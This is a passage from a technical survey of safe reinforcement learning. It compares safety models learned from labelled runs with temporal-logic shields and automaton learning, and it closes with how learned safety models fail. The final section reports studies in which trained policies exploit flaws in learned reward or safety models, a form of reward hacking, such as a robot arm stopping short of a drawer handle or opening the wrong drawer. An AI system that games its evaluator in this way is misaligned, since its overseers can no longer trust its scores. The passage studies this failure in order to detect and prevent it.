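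Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) had used a similar division in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, but their method, SIM, doesn't work from fixed data. It starts from a policy that has already had some training and repeatedly collects new runs. A run is good if it is safe and its reward reaches a threshold, and bad if it is unsafe or its reward falls below a second, lower threshold. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell states and actions in bad runs from those in good runs and in the current policy's runs. The policy then learns to avoid what is typical of the bad ones. (As printed in the main text, the policy update would do the opposite, apparently because of a reversed sign, so the released code is a better guide.)

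### How well the sorted runs work

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on 38 tasks from the public collection that Low, Gong and Kumar later used for pretraining. The table compares TraC with a policy that imitates only safe runs and with the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model trained with the true costs. Each cell gives the average reward and average cost after rescaling, and a cost above 1 breaks the limit.

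| Task group | Imitating safe runs | Constrained Decision Transformer | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| Bullet Safety Gym, 8 tasks | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| MetaDrive, 9 driving tasks | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

TraC kept the average cost within the limit on 34 of the 38 tasks. Imitating safe runs did so on 31, so TraC's main advantage is higher reward, especially in driving, where its reward was almost three times as high. When TraC exceeded the limit, it did so substantially, and on a swimming robot its cost was more than three times the limit.

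Training on both desirable and undesirable runs worked better than training on either alone. In three tasks, training on undesirable runs alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the agent learned what to avoid but not what to do. Hoang and colleagues found the same with SIM on two tasks.

In the main experiments, on six robot tasks, SIM earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the cost limit. On two of these tasks, Hoang and colleagues also trained SIM without the cost values, using only labels showing which trajectories had broken the limit. It still learned safe policies with competitive rewards. But SIM needs good trajectories to imitate. In one of six training runs that started from a random policy, it never reached a high reward. Basing the reward threshold on the best trajectories so far solved this problem.

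### When only some unsafe runs have labels

A fleet operator may have a file of accidents and a large archive of ordinary driving that nobody has checked. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) address this case in *SafeMIL*. For each task, they used 50 "non-preferred" runs, which earned a high reward but broke the constraint, and 200 unlabelled runs, some safe and some unsafe. They gave the learner neither rewards nor costs.

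SafeMIL uses multiple-instance learning to learn a cost for each state and action. It draws a bag of 128 short pieces from the non-preferred runs and another from the unlabelled runs, then adjusts the cost until the first bag has the higher average. This works because the unlabelled bag almost certainly includes something from a safe run. Even if only 10% of the unlabelled runs are safe, the chance that all 128 pieces come from unsafe runs is about 1 in 700,000. The policy then imitates the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost. An increase of 1 in a run's cost cuts its weight to about a seventh.

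SafeMIL had lower costs than every earlier offline method on four of six tasks. With a four-legged walking robot, its cost was 0.9 above that of a policy trained with the true costs and rewards, compared with 25.7 above for the best earlier method. On a circling task, though, SafeMIL's cost was 39.2 above that policy's, compared with 4.8 above for the best earlier method.

The data were also unusually clear-cut, whereas real archives contain many borderline runs. The safe runs came from the lowest-cost quarter of the collection and the unsafe runs from the highest-cost quarter. On the circling task, their average costs were 12 and 255.

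*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), a later method by the same researchers, allows for runs in between. It trains a critic on the learned cost, then trains the policy to imitate recorded actions while keeping the critic's prediction low. During training, the weight on this prediction is 2.7 times its base value when the policy's actions have a predicted cost 1 higher than the recorded actions, and 0.37 times when their predicted cost is 1 lower. OSIL learned safer policies than the methods it was compared with, but its results on the circling task got steadily worse as the number of non-preferred runs fell from 50 to 5.

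### Scores that ignore the order of events

TraC's score adds up one term for every step, and each term depends only on the current state and action. Although Gong and colleagues present the score as a property of the entire trajectory, it can't sort the four runs of hot and cool steps correctly, for the same reason that no cost per step can.

The policies have no memory either. Suppose a robot comes to the edge of a dirty zone twice in each run and is allowed to enter only once. In the recorded data, it enters half of the time at each visit, independently, so a quarter of the runs are unsafe. In the safe runs, it enters only on the first visit, only on the second, or on neither, and these three cases are equally common. A policy that sees only the robot's position and imitates the safe runs will enter on a third of its visits, because they contain two entries for every six visits. It will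 then enter twice in one run out of nine, although none of the runs it imitated did so.

Training on the unsafe runs as well can lower this rate, but a policy without memory can avoid every violation only by never entering. A policy with memory could reproduce the safe runs exactly by entering on a third of first visits, and on half of second visits if it stayed out the first time. Hoang and colleagues prove that a policy is safe if it never produces the unsafe runs and keeps the safe runs in their original proportions. Doing both requires memory in this example.

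| Method | What the classifier or cost model reads | What the policy reads | Fixed data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraC | Current state and action, added up over the run | Current state | Yes |
| SIM | Current state and action | Current state | No |
| SafeMIL | Current state and action | Current state | Yes |
| OSIL | Current state and action | Current state | Yes |

Cutting runs into segments makes order even harder to learn. In the driving tasks, TraC trains on segments a quarter as long as the run. Each segment has at most a one-in-three chance of including any particular moment, so most segments of a run with a single violation would contain nothing wrong. Gong and colleagues don't describe relabelling these segments, so they presumably still count as undesirable. SafeMIL usually trains on segments of five or ten steps, but when Burnwal and colleagues tried single steps on a swimming robot,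 its safety hardly changed. Single steps carry no information about their order, which suggests that the task doesn't require any.

None of these papers tested a rule that depends on the order of events. Their tasks mostly limit speed, contact with hazards or time outside a safe area. The Constrained Decision Transformer uses a sequence model as its policy, but such tasks give it little chance to benefit from remembering the past.

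*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* comes closer, because its cost model reads each run from the start. The cost it assigns to a hot step can therefore depend on whether the previous step was hot. But its critic and policy read only the current state and action, so the critic averages the costs of the two cases. Passing the cost model's memory to both, as SafeSAC-H does with the summary vector, would fix this. The experiments would not have shown the difference, because they only required a car to keep its distance and a robot arm to stay out of a sphere.

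Other work defines safety in similar ways. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) learns from judgments about which of two segments is safer, and uses safe or unsafe labels on whole runs for calibration. A run is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for zero violations, but assumes that the safety cost of a step depends only on the state it leads to, which excludes the server-room rule.

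### Safety and reward in one label

TraC's undesirable set can include both crashes and slow but safe rides. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rides are unsafe, and $x$ and $y$ are both 50, as in TraC's settings for Safety Gymnasium. The undesirable set then contains the 100 unsafe rides and the 450 slowest safe ones, so 82% of it is safe. Gong and colleagues weight the runs, but the weights don't separate the two faults. Every unsafe run has a weight of 1. A safe run's weight rises as its reward falls and reaches 1 if it has the lowest reward in the collection, so the slowest safe ride can count as much as a crash.

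Merging the two faults makes training simpler. TraC needs no critic or Lagrange multiplier, so it avoids the instability of adjusting a policy and a multiplier together. However, whoever sorts the runs decides how to trade reward against safety. By contrast, if a separate safety model supplies the constraint, a designer can raise the required safe rate from 90% to 99% and train a new policy with the same labels.

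TraC has a setting for the relative weight of the two sets, but it isn't tied to a safe rate, and changing it doesn't reliably raise or lower the cost. On a task with a circling four-legged robot, Gong and colleagues tried values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the rescaled costs were 0.98, 0.98, 1.18 and 0.92. A designer who wants a stricter limit has to sort the runs again. This is easy when the data include total costs, and Gong and colleagues trained policies for three limits on each task. When the data include only a person's verdicts, somebody has to judge the runs again.

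SafeMIL and OSIL avoid merging the labels, since "non-preferred" refers to unsafe runs with a high reward. Both methods assume that the recorded runs they imitate earn high rewards. If the archive were full of runs in which the car hardly moved, they would learn to imitate those. A designer can adjust the balance without relabelling by changing OSIL's base weight, but has to find the right value by trial and error because OSIL has no target for the share of safe runs.

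### Where the recordings end

Suppose a building's logs never contain an air flow above 60%, and a classifier trained on them wrongly rates a flow of 90% as safe. An agent that learns by trial and error would use that flow and overheat the servers, and the technician's label would then correct the classifier. TraCeS depends on such corrections. With fixed data, the agent never tries the higher flow during training, so no servers overheat, but the classifier's mistake remains. Training can even steer the policy towards such mistakes, because it optimises for behaviour that the classifier rates highly.

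The usual precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. TraC does this through its reference policy, and the effect is large. In Bullet Safety Gym, Gong and colleagues replaced the trained reference policy with one that made all actions equally likely. The average cost rose from 0.52 to 0.99, mostly because of one task where it rose from 0.98 to 4.73. When they left out the initial imitation training, the average cost rose to 2.71 and the reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12.

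A policy that stays close to the data also can't learn a good route that no recorded driver took. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* warns that mostly unsafe runs may make the policy overcautious, and that too few safe runs may leave the right behaviour undetermined. When the safety rule depends on history, a policy can break it even while taking familiar actions in familiar states. The robot at the edge of the dirty zone sometimes entered twice, although everything it did on each visit also appeared in a safe run.

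Someone also has to check whether the finished policy is safe. All these methods avoid or limit trials during training, but the researchers measured safety by running the policies in a simulator. In the experiments on cost inference, they trained policies with several cost budgets and reported the one with the fewest violations. A hospital can't choose a treatment policy by testing several on patients, so it would need a reliable simulator or a doctor who checks each of the policy's decisions before anyone acts on it.

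## How do rules written in temporal logic compare with learned safety models?

If a designer can write a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, and has a rough model of the environment, a program can keep the agent from breaking the rule from its first step onward. A learned safety model needs only labelled trajectories, but it can't guarantee this. Researchers have also tried combining the two approaches by learning the temporal logic rule from labelled trajectories.

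### The server-room rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". If $p$ and $q$ are statements about a single step, $X\,p$ means that $p$ holds at the next step, $G\,p$ that it holds at every step from now on, $F\,p$ that it holds at some step, and $p\,U\,q$ that $p$ holds until $q$ does. With C for a cool step, the server-room rule is

$$\varphi = G\,(C \lor X\,C),$$

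which requires every step to be cool or to be followed by a cool one. LTL describes infinite runs, so a finite run that ends on a single hot step still counts as safe, because the next step could be cool.

A program can check the formula by working out, after each step, what the rest of the run must satisfy. After a cool step, the rest must satisfy $\varphi$ again. After a hot step, it must satisfy $C \land \varphi$, since the next step must be cool. If that step is also hot, no continuation can satisfy the formula.

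| Run | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCHC | $C \land \varphi$ | $\varphi$ | $C \land \varphi$ | $\varphi$ |
| HHCC | $C \land \varphi$ | violated | violated | violated |

Only three different requirements ever occur, so a machine with three states, matching the three values of the hand-made counter, can monitor the rule. Such a machine is called a safety automaton. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that a program can derive one from any safety rule in LTL. Adding the automaton's current state to the agent's state makes the rule Markovian.

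In LTL, somebody has to decide beforehand which readings count as hot. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measurements and time intervals. If $x$ is the server room's temperature, the rule becomes

$$G\,\neg\big(x>21 \,\land\, F_{[1,1]}(x>21)\big),$$

where $F_{[1,1]}$ means "exactly one step later". STL can also measure how clearly a run satisfies or violates a formula. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, list the rules for this number, called the robustness. The statement $x > c$ has the value $x - c$, "not" reverses the sign, "and" and "always" take the minimum, and "or" and "eventually" take the maximum. For the server room, this gives

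$$\rho=\min_t\,\max(21-x_t,\;21-x_{t+1}).$$

The safe run (20.6, 20.8, 21.3 and 20.7°C) has a robustness of 0.2, and the unsafe run (20.6, 21.2, 21.3 and 20.7°C) has a robustness of −0.2. The safe run would therefore stay safe if every reading were 0.1°C higher, which can't be inferred from a safe label alone.

### Costs and rewards from an automaton

Planning researchers used temporal logic for rewards long before it became common in safe reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove used formulas about the past to describe rewards that depend on history, and showed how to make such rewards Markovian by adding variables to the state.

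A reward machine does the same job with an automaton. The definition in *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) includes a labelling function, which determines after each step which events have just happened, such as "server room hot". The machine then moves to a new state that depends on those events, and its state determines which reward function applies. For a safety rule, the machine can assign a cost of 1 when it enters the violated state, as the hand-made counter did.

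*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) shows that an agent learns from less experience if it can inspect the reward machine. One of the paper's techniques is counterfactual reasoning. Suppose the controller lets in warm air after a cool step and the server room rises to 21.3°C. The room would have reached the same temperature if the automaton had been in the state for "previous step hot", so the program can add an imaginary experience in which the same action completes a violation. This is harder with a learned summary vector, because nobody knows which vectors represent which histories.

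### Blocking an action before it is too late

Even with the right cost, an agent has to break the rule to learn from it. A shield prevents this by blocking or replacing dangerous actions. To build one, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the safety automaton with an abstraction, a coarse model of everything the environment might do. They treat the result as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits. A program computes the winning region, the set of situations from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of this region.

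Suppose that in one step the server room warms by at most 0.4°C with the heating on and cools by at least 0.1°C with it off. After a hot reading, turning the heating off guarantees a cool reading next only if the hot one was no higher than 21.1°C. The shield must therefore block heating whenever the room is above 20.7°C, because the next reading could exceed 21.1°C. At 20.8°C, for example, the room is still cool and the rule permits one hot reading, but heating might make a second one unavoidable.

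Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the valve rule also depends on history. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks the valve from opening when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres, since up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

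The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or check the agent's chosen action and replace it if necessary. If the shield replaces actions, it has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions.

In one experiment, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The bomb rule is much like the one for the server room. Building the shield took two seconds. The shielded robot learned faster than an unshielded one, and an unshielded robot with large penalties for violations didn't reach the highest reward. This is a favourable case because the grid was small and the abstraction was exact.

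### What the guarantee assumes

A shield guarantees safety only if the rule is right, the sensors report the relevant events correctly and the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. If the heating can actually warm the server room by 0.6°C in one step, the shield still permits heating at 20.7°C. The next reading may be 21.3°C, and the one after that 21.2°C even with the heating off. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into the game by having the controller win automatically once the environment does something the abstraction rules out.

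An abstraction that is too cautious keeps the servers safe but reduces the reward. If the designer assumes that the room can warm by a degree in one step, the shield blocks heating above 20.1°C, far below 21.75°C, where the heating task's reward is highest.

Some methods relax these assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the strict division into safe and unsafe actions with probabilities, so a shield can work with noisy sensor readings. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps the probability of satisfying a time-limited rule above a chosen threshold from the first training run.

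*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) presents a framework that enforces signal temporal logic (STL) rules over continuous measurements throughout training and works with model-free learning. The rules can involve targets that move along unknown paths or require regular visits to a charger. Enforcing them throughout training matters because a robot that has to recharge every hour must do so while it is still learning.

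### Shields that tolerate some risk

In an environment with chance events, perfect safety may be impossible, or possible only if the agent does almost nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risk of each action with that of the safest one available. With $v(a)$ as the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after action $a$, their shield permits $a$ if

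$$\delta\, v(a) \le \min_{a'} v(a').$$

If $\delta$ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2%.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while being chased by ghosts. They learned the ghosts' behavior from observation and calculated risks over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded agent won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without a shield. With three ghosts, it won 7% compared with 1%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being encircled. Building the shield for the largest maze took almost six hours. The agent won no games there with or without the shield, but it scored higher with it.

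These shields limit the risk of each action, but small risks can add up over a run. In a power-management task in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026), the permitted failure probability was 5%, but an agent trained for reward alone failed with a probability of 47.9%. A variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield, which caps each action's increase in risk at a fixed amount, permitted every action and so left the failure probability unchanged.

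Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the total risk and still permit every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the left or the right door, each door has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and crashes are acceptable in up to half of all runs. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one of the doors is then acceptable, whichever door it is. But when the robot is at one door, the shield has no information about what it would have done at the other. If the shield permits both shortcuts, a robot that takes whichever one it reaches will always crash. If the shield blocks either shortcut, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

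The proposed shield at first permits only the safest choices. After each run, it adds choices the agent proposed, as long as even the riskiest permitted policy stays within the limit. In the power-management task, it brought the failure probability down to 4.7% while permitting 84% of the agent's actions, compared with 77% for a classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk.

Such a shield needs memory of the run even when the safety rule is as simple as "do not crash", because the actions it can allow depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. In the larger of two drone-delivery tasks, with a permitted crash probability of 20%, a shield with memory allowed 74% of the actions of an agent trained only for reward, while one without memory allowed 16%. All of these guarantees require the exact transition probabilities, which are not known for a real drone as they are in simulation.

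### Is it better to write the rule or learn it?

Low and colleagues object that a designer can't write a rule against a side effect that nobody has foreseen. This objection is decisive for the heating system, but it is weaker where the rule is already written down. For example, a regulation sets the limits on lorry drivers' hours, so learning them from labelled journeys would only introduce errors.

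They also object that the abstraction takes experts considerable work. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that this is their method's main drawback but argue that it is unavoidable, because a program can't prevent unsafe actions without some information about which actions are unsafe. This is true if no violation is acceptable, even during training. Learned safety models avoid the work only because somebody has already recorded violations or because the agent commits them in a simulator.

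A third objection is that building the shield separately from the policy may rule out good strategies. This depends on how much risk is tolerated. For rules that permit no violation at all, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction, so little reward is lost if the abstraction is precise. But Low and colleagues tolerate side effects in 5% of runs, and Heck and colleagues' proof supports the objection when there is such a limit. A planner that trains a single policy avoids the problem because it can estimate that policy's risk over all possible runs, including what the robot does at both doors.

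The arguments for written rules are that they offer guarantees and that people can inspect them. Yifru and Baheri describe temporal logic as precise and readable, and machine-learning models as often opaque. An engineer who reads $G\,(C \lor X\,C)$ can see that it permits isolated hot steps, and can correct it if even a single hot step damages the servers. The engineer can't check a recurrent network this way by reading its weights, and can only test it on more runs.

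### Learning a formula from labels

A learned formula would be readable, and nobody would need to know the rule beforehand. The simplest way to learn one is to start from a template with unknown numbers. For the heating system, the template might be "room $r$ is never above $c$ degrees for $k$ steps in a row". With five rooms, limits from 20 to 23.5°C in steps of 0.1°C, and up to ten steps, there are $5 \times 36 \times 10 = 1{,}800$ formulas, and a program could check all of them against the technician's labels. The designer would need to suspect that harm comes from some room staying hot, but not that it's the server room. If the harm came from rapid swings in temperature instead, no formula of this form would fit.

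Yifru and Baheri learned the numbers in a formula template while training a policy. Their method starts with ten safe and ten unsafe runs and searches for numbers that make the formula misclassify the smallest share of each. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next numbers to try. The method then trains a policy with a cost of 1 for each state that violates the formula, runs the policy 50 times and collects a label for each run. It repeats these steps until enough of the new runs are safe.

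The tests used three simulated tasks. In one, a robot moves in a circle between two boundaries whose positions are unknown. In another, it drives to goals while avoiding eight circular hazards whose 16 coordinates are unknown. In the third, a running robot has an unknown speed limit. The table gives average reward and average violations per run at the end of training, over three training runs. The numbers of labelled runs are calculated from the average number of rounds.

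| Task | Labelled runs | No safety rule | Learned formula | True formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | about 470 | 111.3 / 390.3 | 57.0 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 1.4 |
| Hazards | about 870 | 28.2 / 48.8 | 16.5 / 24.3 | 11.5 / 4.9 |
| Speed limit | about 320 | 10,371 / 957.6 | 2,115 / 0.6 | 2,676 / 1.7 |

A few hundred labels are far fewer than the 400,000 runs that SafeSAC-H's safety model used for each task, but the template had already supplied most of the rule. The results were good for the circle and the speed limit but poor for the hazards, where half of the violations remained with the learned formula. The formula placed one hazard about 0.6 units from its true position, which is more than the hazard's radius of 0.4.

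The learned formula misclassified about 5% of the labelled runs in the hazard task, so a policy can again be poor even when the classification error is small. For the speed limit, the learned value was 3.35 and the true one 3.21, yet the formula misclassified no runs, so no labelled run had a top speed between the two. Yifru and Baheri also had a program assign the labels from the true rule, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

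All three rules concern single states, so the experiment doesn't test rules that depend on history, and the method doesn't search over the time intervals in formulas. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), searches for the formula itself with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The paper tests this only in grid worlds. Other methods build formulas with decision trees, which sort runs by a series of simple tests. Without a template, the number of candidate formulas grows quickly with their length.

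### Learning an automaton from labels

A program can easily build an automaton that agrees with a set of labelled runs by creating a separate state for every prefix and marking the last state of each run as safe or unsafe. For the four runs HCHC, CHCH, HHCC and CCHH, this gives 15 states, including the starting state. But such an automaton can't classify runs outside that set. To generalise, the program has to merge prefixes into fewer states.

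HCH and HHC can't be merged into one state, because adding C to the first gives a safe run and adding C to the second gives an unsafe one. Each merge also forces others, since prefixes that share a state must still share one after the same next step. An early merge that looks harmless can therefore lead to a contradiction much later. There are about 14 million ways to assign 15 prefixes to three states. A set of 100 runs of 48 steps can have up to 4,800 prefixes, and the number of ways to assign that many to three states has about 2,300 digits.

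Gold proved in *Complexity of Automaton Identification from Given Data* (1978) that deciding whether an automaton with at most a given number of states fits a set of labelled examples is NP-complete, so this difficulty is inherent in the problem. A method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, such as colouring a map with as few colours as possible so that neighbouring regions differ.

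Gold's result concerns the worst case, and practical systems work around it. Some set a small maximum number of states and use a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for a solution to a set of logical conditions. Others merge states greedily and accept an automaton that may be larger than necessary. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the number of nodes in their finite state controller in advance, although its training may still end at a local optimum.

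Another way around the problem is to let the learner query a teacher. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), Angluin showed that the learner can find the smallest automaton efficiently if the teacher labels any run it chooses and supplies a counterexample whenever its proposed automaton is wrong. A technician with a simulator could label the chosen runs, but would have trouble confirming that no counterexample exists.

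Automata learning can also reduce the work of building an abstraction. Heck and colleagues cite methods that learn an approximate model of the environment while the policy trains. They note that shields built on learned models could be provably safe if the models came with formal guarantees of accuracy.

The smallest automaton that fits the labels may still be the wrong one. No two-state automaton fits the labels of the four runs, but the three-state automaton for the server-room rule does. A three-state automaton for "never cool twice in a row" fits equally well, because both unsafe runs contain two cool steps in a row and neither safe run does. Labeling the run CCCC safe would rule out this second automaton. Without that label, a program might choose it, and a shield built from it would make the controller overheat the servers after every cool step.

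## How can a learned safety model fail?

A learned safety model does the most harm when it rates an unsafe run as safe, because training then does nothing to steer the policy away from that run. Rating a safe run as unsafe is less harmful because it only lowers the reward the policy earns.

### High accuracy on old trajectories

Suppose the model flags each run of the current policy as unsafe or lets it pass. Every unsafe run is either flagged or missed, so

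$$\Pr_\pi(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \Pr_\pi(\text{flagged}) + \Pr_\pi(\text{unsafe and missed}).$$

Training controls only the first term. The designer can't infer the second term from the model's test accuracy, because both terms refer to the current policy's runs, while the test data come from older policies.

For example, 50 of 10,000 logged heating runs might contain an unusual burst of warm air that overheats the servers, and the model might classify all 50 as safe. If it makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99.5%. If a new policy used this burst in every run, every run would be unsafe, but the model would predict an unsafe rate of zero.

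A 1% error rate on old data limits how often the model misses violations under a new policy if the new policy behaves similarly enough. If no run is more than $K$ times as likely under the new policy as in the old data, the model misses violations in at most $K$% of the new runs. But $K$ can be very large. If a policy makes each of 100 actions in a sequence 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 14,000 times as likely.

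In deriving TraCeS, Low, Gong and Kumar assume that the safety model predicts well on the current policy's runs. They report the model's accuracy before policy training only for reference and say that this accuracy is not the main indicator of safety.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* measures the safety critic's errors on the actions that the trained policy takes. It judges each step by the highest cost in the rest of the run, and reports that the critic classified a non-negligible fraction of unsafe actions as safe. Some of these errors may be due to the policy's later actions.

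Changed conditions can have the same effect as a changed policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares its safety critic with SafeFall, an existing failure predictor. The two were similarly accurate in most cases, but SafeFall misclassified more unsafe episodes as safe, particularly under disturbances on uneven terrain. The new critic is designed to be cautious when it is uncertain, so it also raised more false alarms.

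The main remedy is to label new runs and retrain the model as the policy changes, which TraCeS does throughout training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem in language models, where a reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs has to score new outputs as the policy changes. Retraining the reward model at intervals, with more weight on examples typical of the current policy, significantly improved summaries and chatbot answers. Reweighting can't help with behaviour that never occurs in the old data, so a safety model needs new labels to cover it.

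### Policies that exploit the model's mistakes

Training the agent also makes the safety model's mistakes more common, because it selects for runs that earn a high reward and are labeled safe. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes. The 100 fastest are unsafe, and the safety model flags 95 of them. The model labels 99.5% of all routes correctly, but a planner that picks the fastest route labeled safe will pick one of the five unsafe routes the model missed.

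Some exploitation may be unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves this for learned models of the environment when the class of possible policies is rich enough. It also notes that small, rare errors are unlikely to matter for safety in practice.

The most detailed recent experiments concern learned rewards, but the incentive is the same for a learned cost. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained reward models on people's choices between pairs of short clips. At every step, a planner drew 256 action sequences close to what an imitation policy would do, scored them with the reward model, and executed the first action of their weighted average. The weights are similar in a gentle search, while a hard search gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring sequence.

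In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. The imitation policy alone succeeded in all ten runs. A reward model trained on 300 pairs labelled by one of the researchers predicted 97% of held-out labels correctly, but hard search using this model opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. The arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. With the true reward, the same search succeeded every time and got more reward than the imitation policy, so the reward model caused the failure.

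Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor guide to how well a model scored the planner's candidates, because the held-out pairs differed from the ones the planner had to compare. A model trained on 500 computer-generated labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns.

Bakshi and Bose also prove that the true gain from searching can fall short of the predicted gain by up to $\sigma_e s$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the candidate plans and $s$ measures how far the planner's weights are from equal. The value of $s$ is 0 when the weights are equal and about 16 when all the weight is on the best of 256 candidates. In the second case, even a small error can cause a shortfall larger than the predicted gain.

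The planner didn't always exploit learned rewards. When the arm had to open a window, searching harder helped at every number of labels tested, because the model ranked the planner's candidates well.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a form of exploitation that is harder to notice. They trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that judges success from camera images. The success rate rose 10.2 percentage points, from a starting rate of 17.2%, so the training appeared to work. But the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's true success signal instead, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose only 1.6.

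The effect carried over to a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of its trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

Robometer scored a success above a failure in 85% of random pairs, but in only 54% when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were runs in which little happened, and these were easy to recognise. A policy that replaces some of these runs with wrong-drawer runs improves its score. A safety model could fail in the same way if it detected crashes reliably but missed one kind of violation that saves time.

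This explanation gives designers a test they can apply before training. Luo and colleagues expect a type of failure to become more common if its average score is higher than the average for the runs it would replace. In a block-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements the robot would exploit. The share of runs with the wrong block on top rose only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%.

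In Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening experiments, the most effective remedy was to label the optimiser's own behaviour. With 500 computer-generated labels from old data, hard search succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the labels came from the planner's own runs, it succeeded in 8 of 10. It succeeded in all 10 when the reward also came from five models, with a penalty subtracted where they disagreed. Disagreement alone is an unreliable warning because models trained on the same labels share mistakes, and it understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

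### Wrong labels and few labels

Low, Gong and Kumar tested TraCeS with wrong labels by flipping each label with a fixed probability, both in pretraining and later. The table gives the average true cost with 1,000 labelled runs per task. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Reward lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 7% |
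| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 8% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 37% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 19% |

The TraCeS paper concludes that its method is robust to moderate noise. The results support this for three of the four tasks, where the cost stays within the limit with up to 10% of labels wrong. But on Hopper, 5% wrong labels push the average cost well over the limit. At 20%, three of the four tasks exceed it.

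The loss of reward fits their explanation that noisy labels make the model's predictions more variable, which makes the bound used in training stricter. That explanation doesn't account for Hopper, where the cost rises.

Randomly flipped labels are a mild form of error because many of them contradict other labels from the same run, and the rest tend to cancel out across runs. But if a person consistently overlooks one kind of violation, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, and the model learns the mistake. The best protection is to have a second person label some of the runs.

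The person who checks the result should also be different from the one who labelled the training data. Bakshi and Bose tried setting the strength of the planner's search from one person's comparisons of 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. When that person had also labelled the training data, the arm opened the drawer in five of ten runs. When the other researcher made the comparisons, the planner hardly searched and the arm opened the drawer in all ten.

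A shortage of labels mostly reduces the reward. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks, while the cost-threshold baseline exceeded it on ten. TraCeS's reward was 25% lower on Walker2d, 13% lower on Ant and almost unchanged on CarRun compared with the main experiments, which used several thousand runs per task. Leaving out pretraining had a similar effect.

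The only TraCeS test with human labels used the simulated HalfCheetah, which had to stay upright for 150 steps. One person watched 100 trajectories for each of three training runs and marked those in which the cheetah fell. The same person then judged ten new trajectories from each resulting policy, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation across training runs |
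|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
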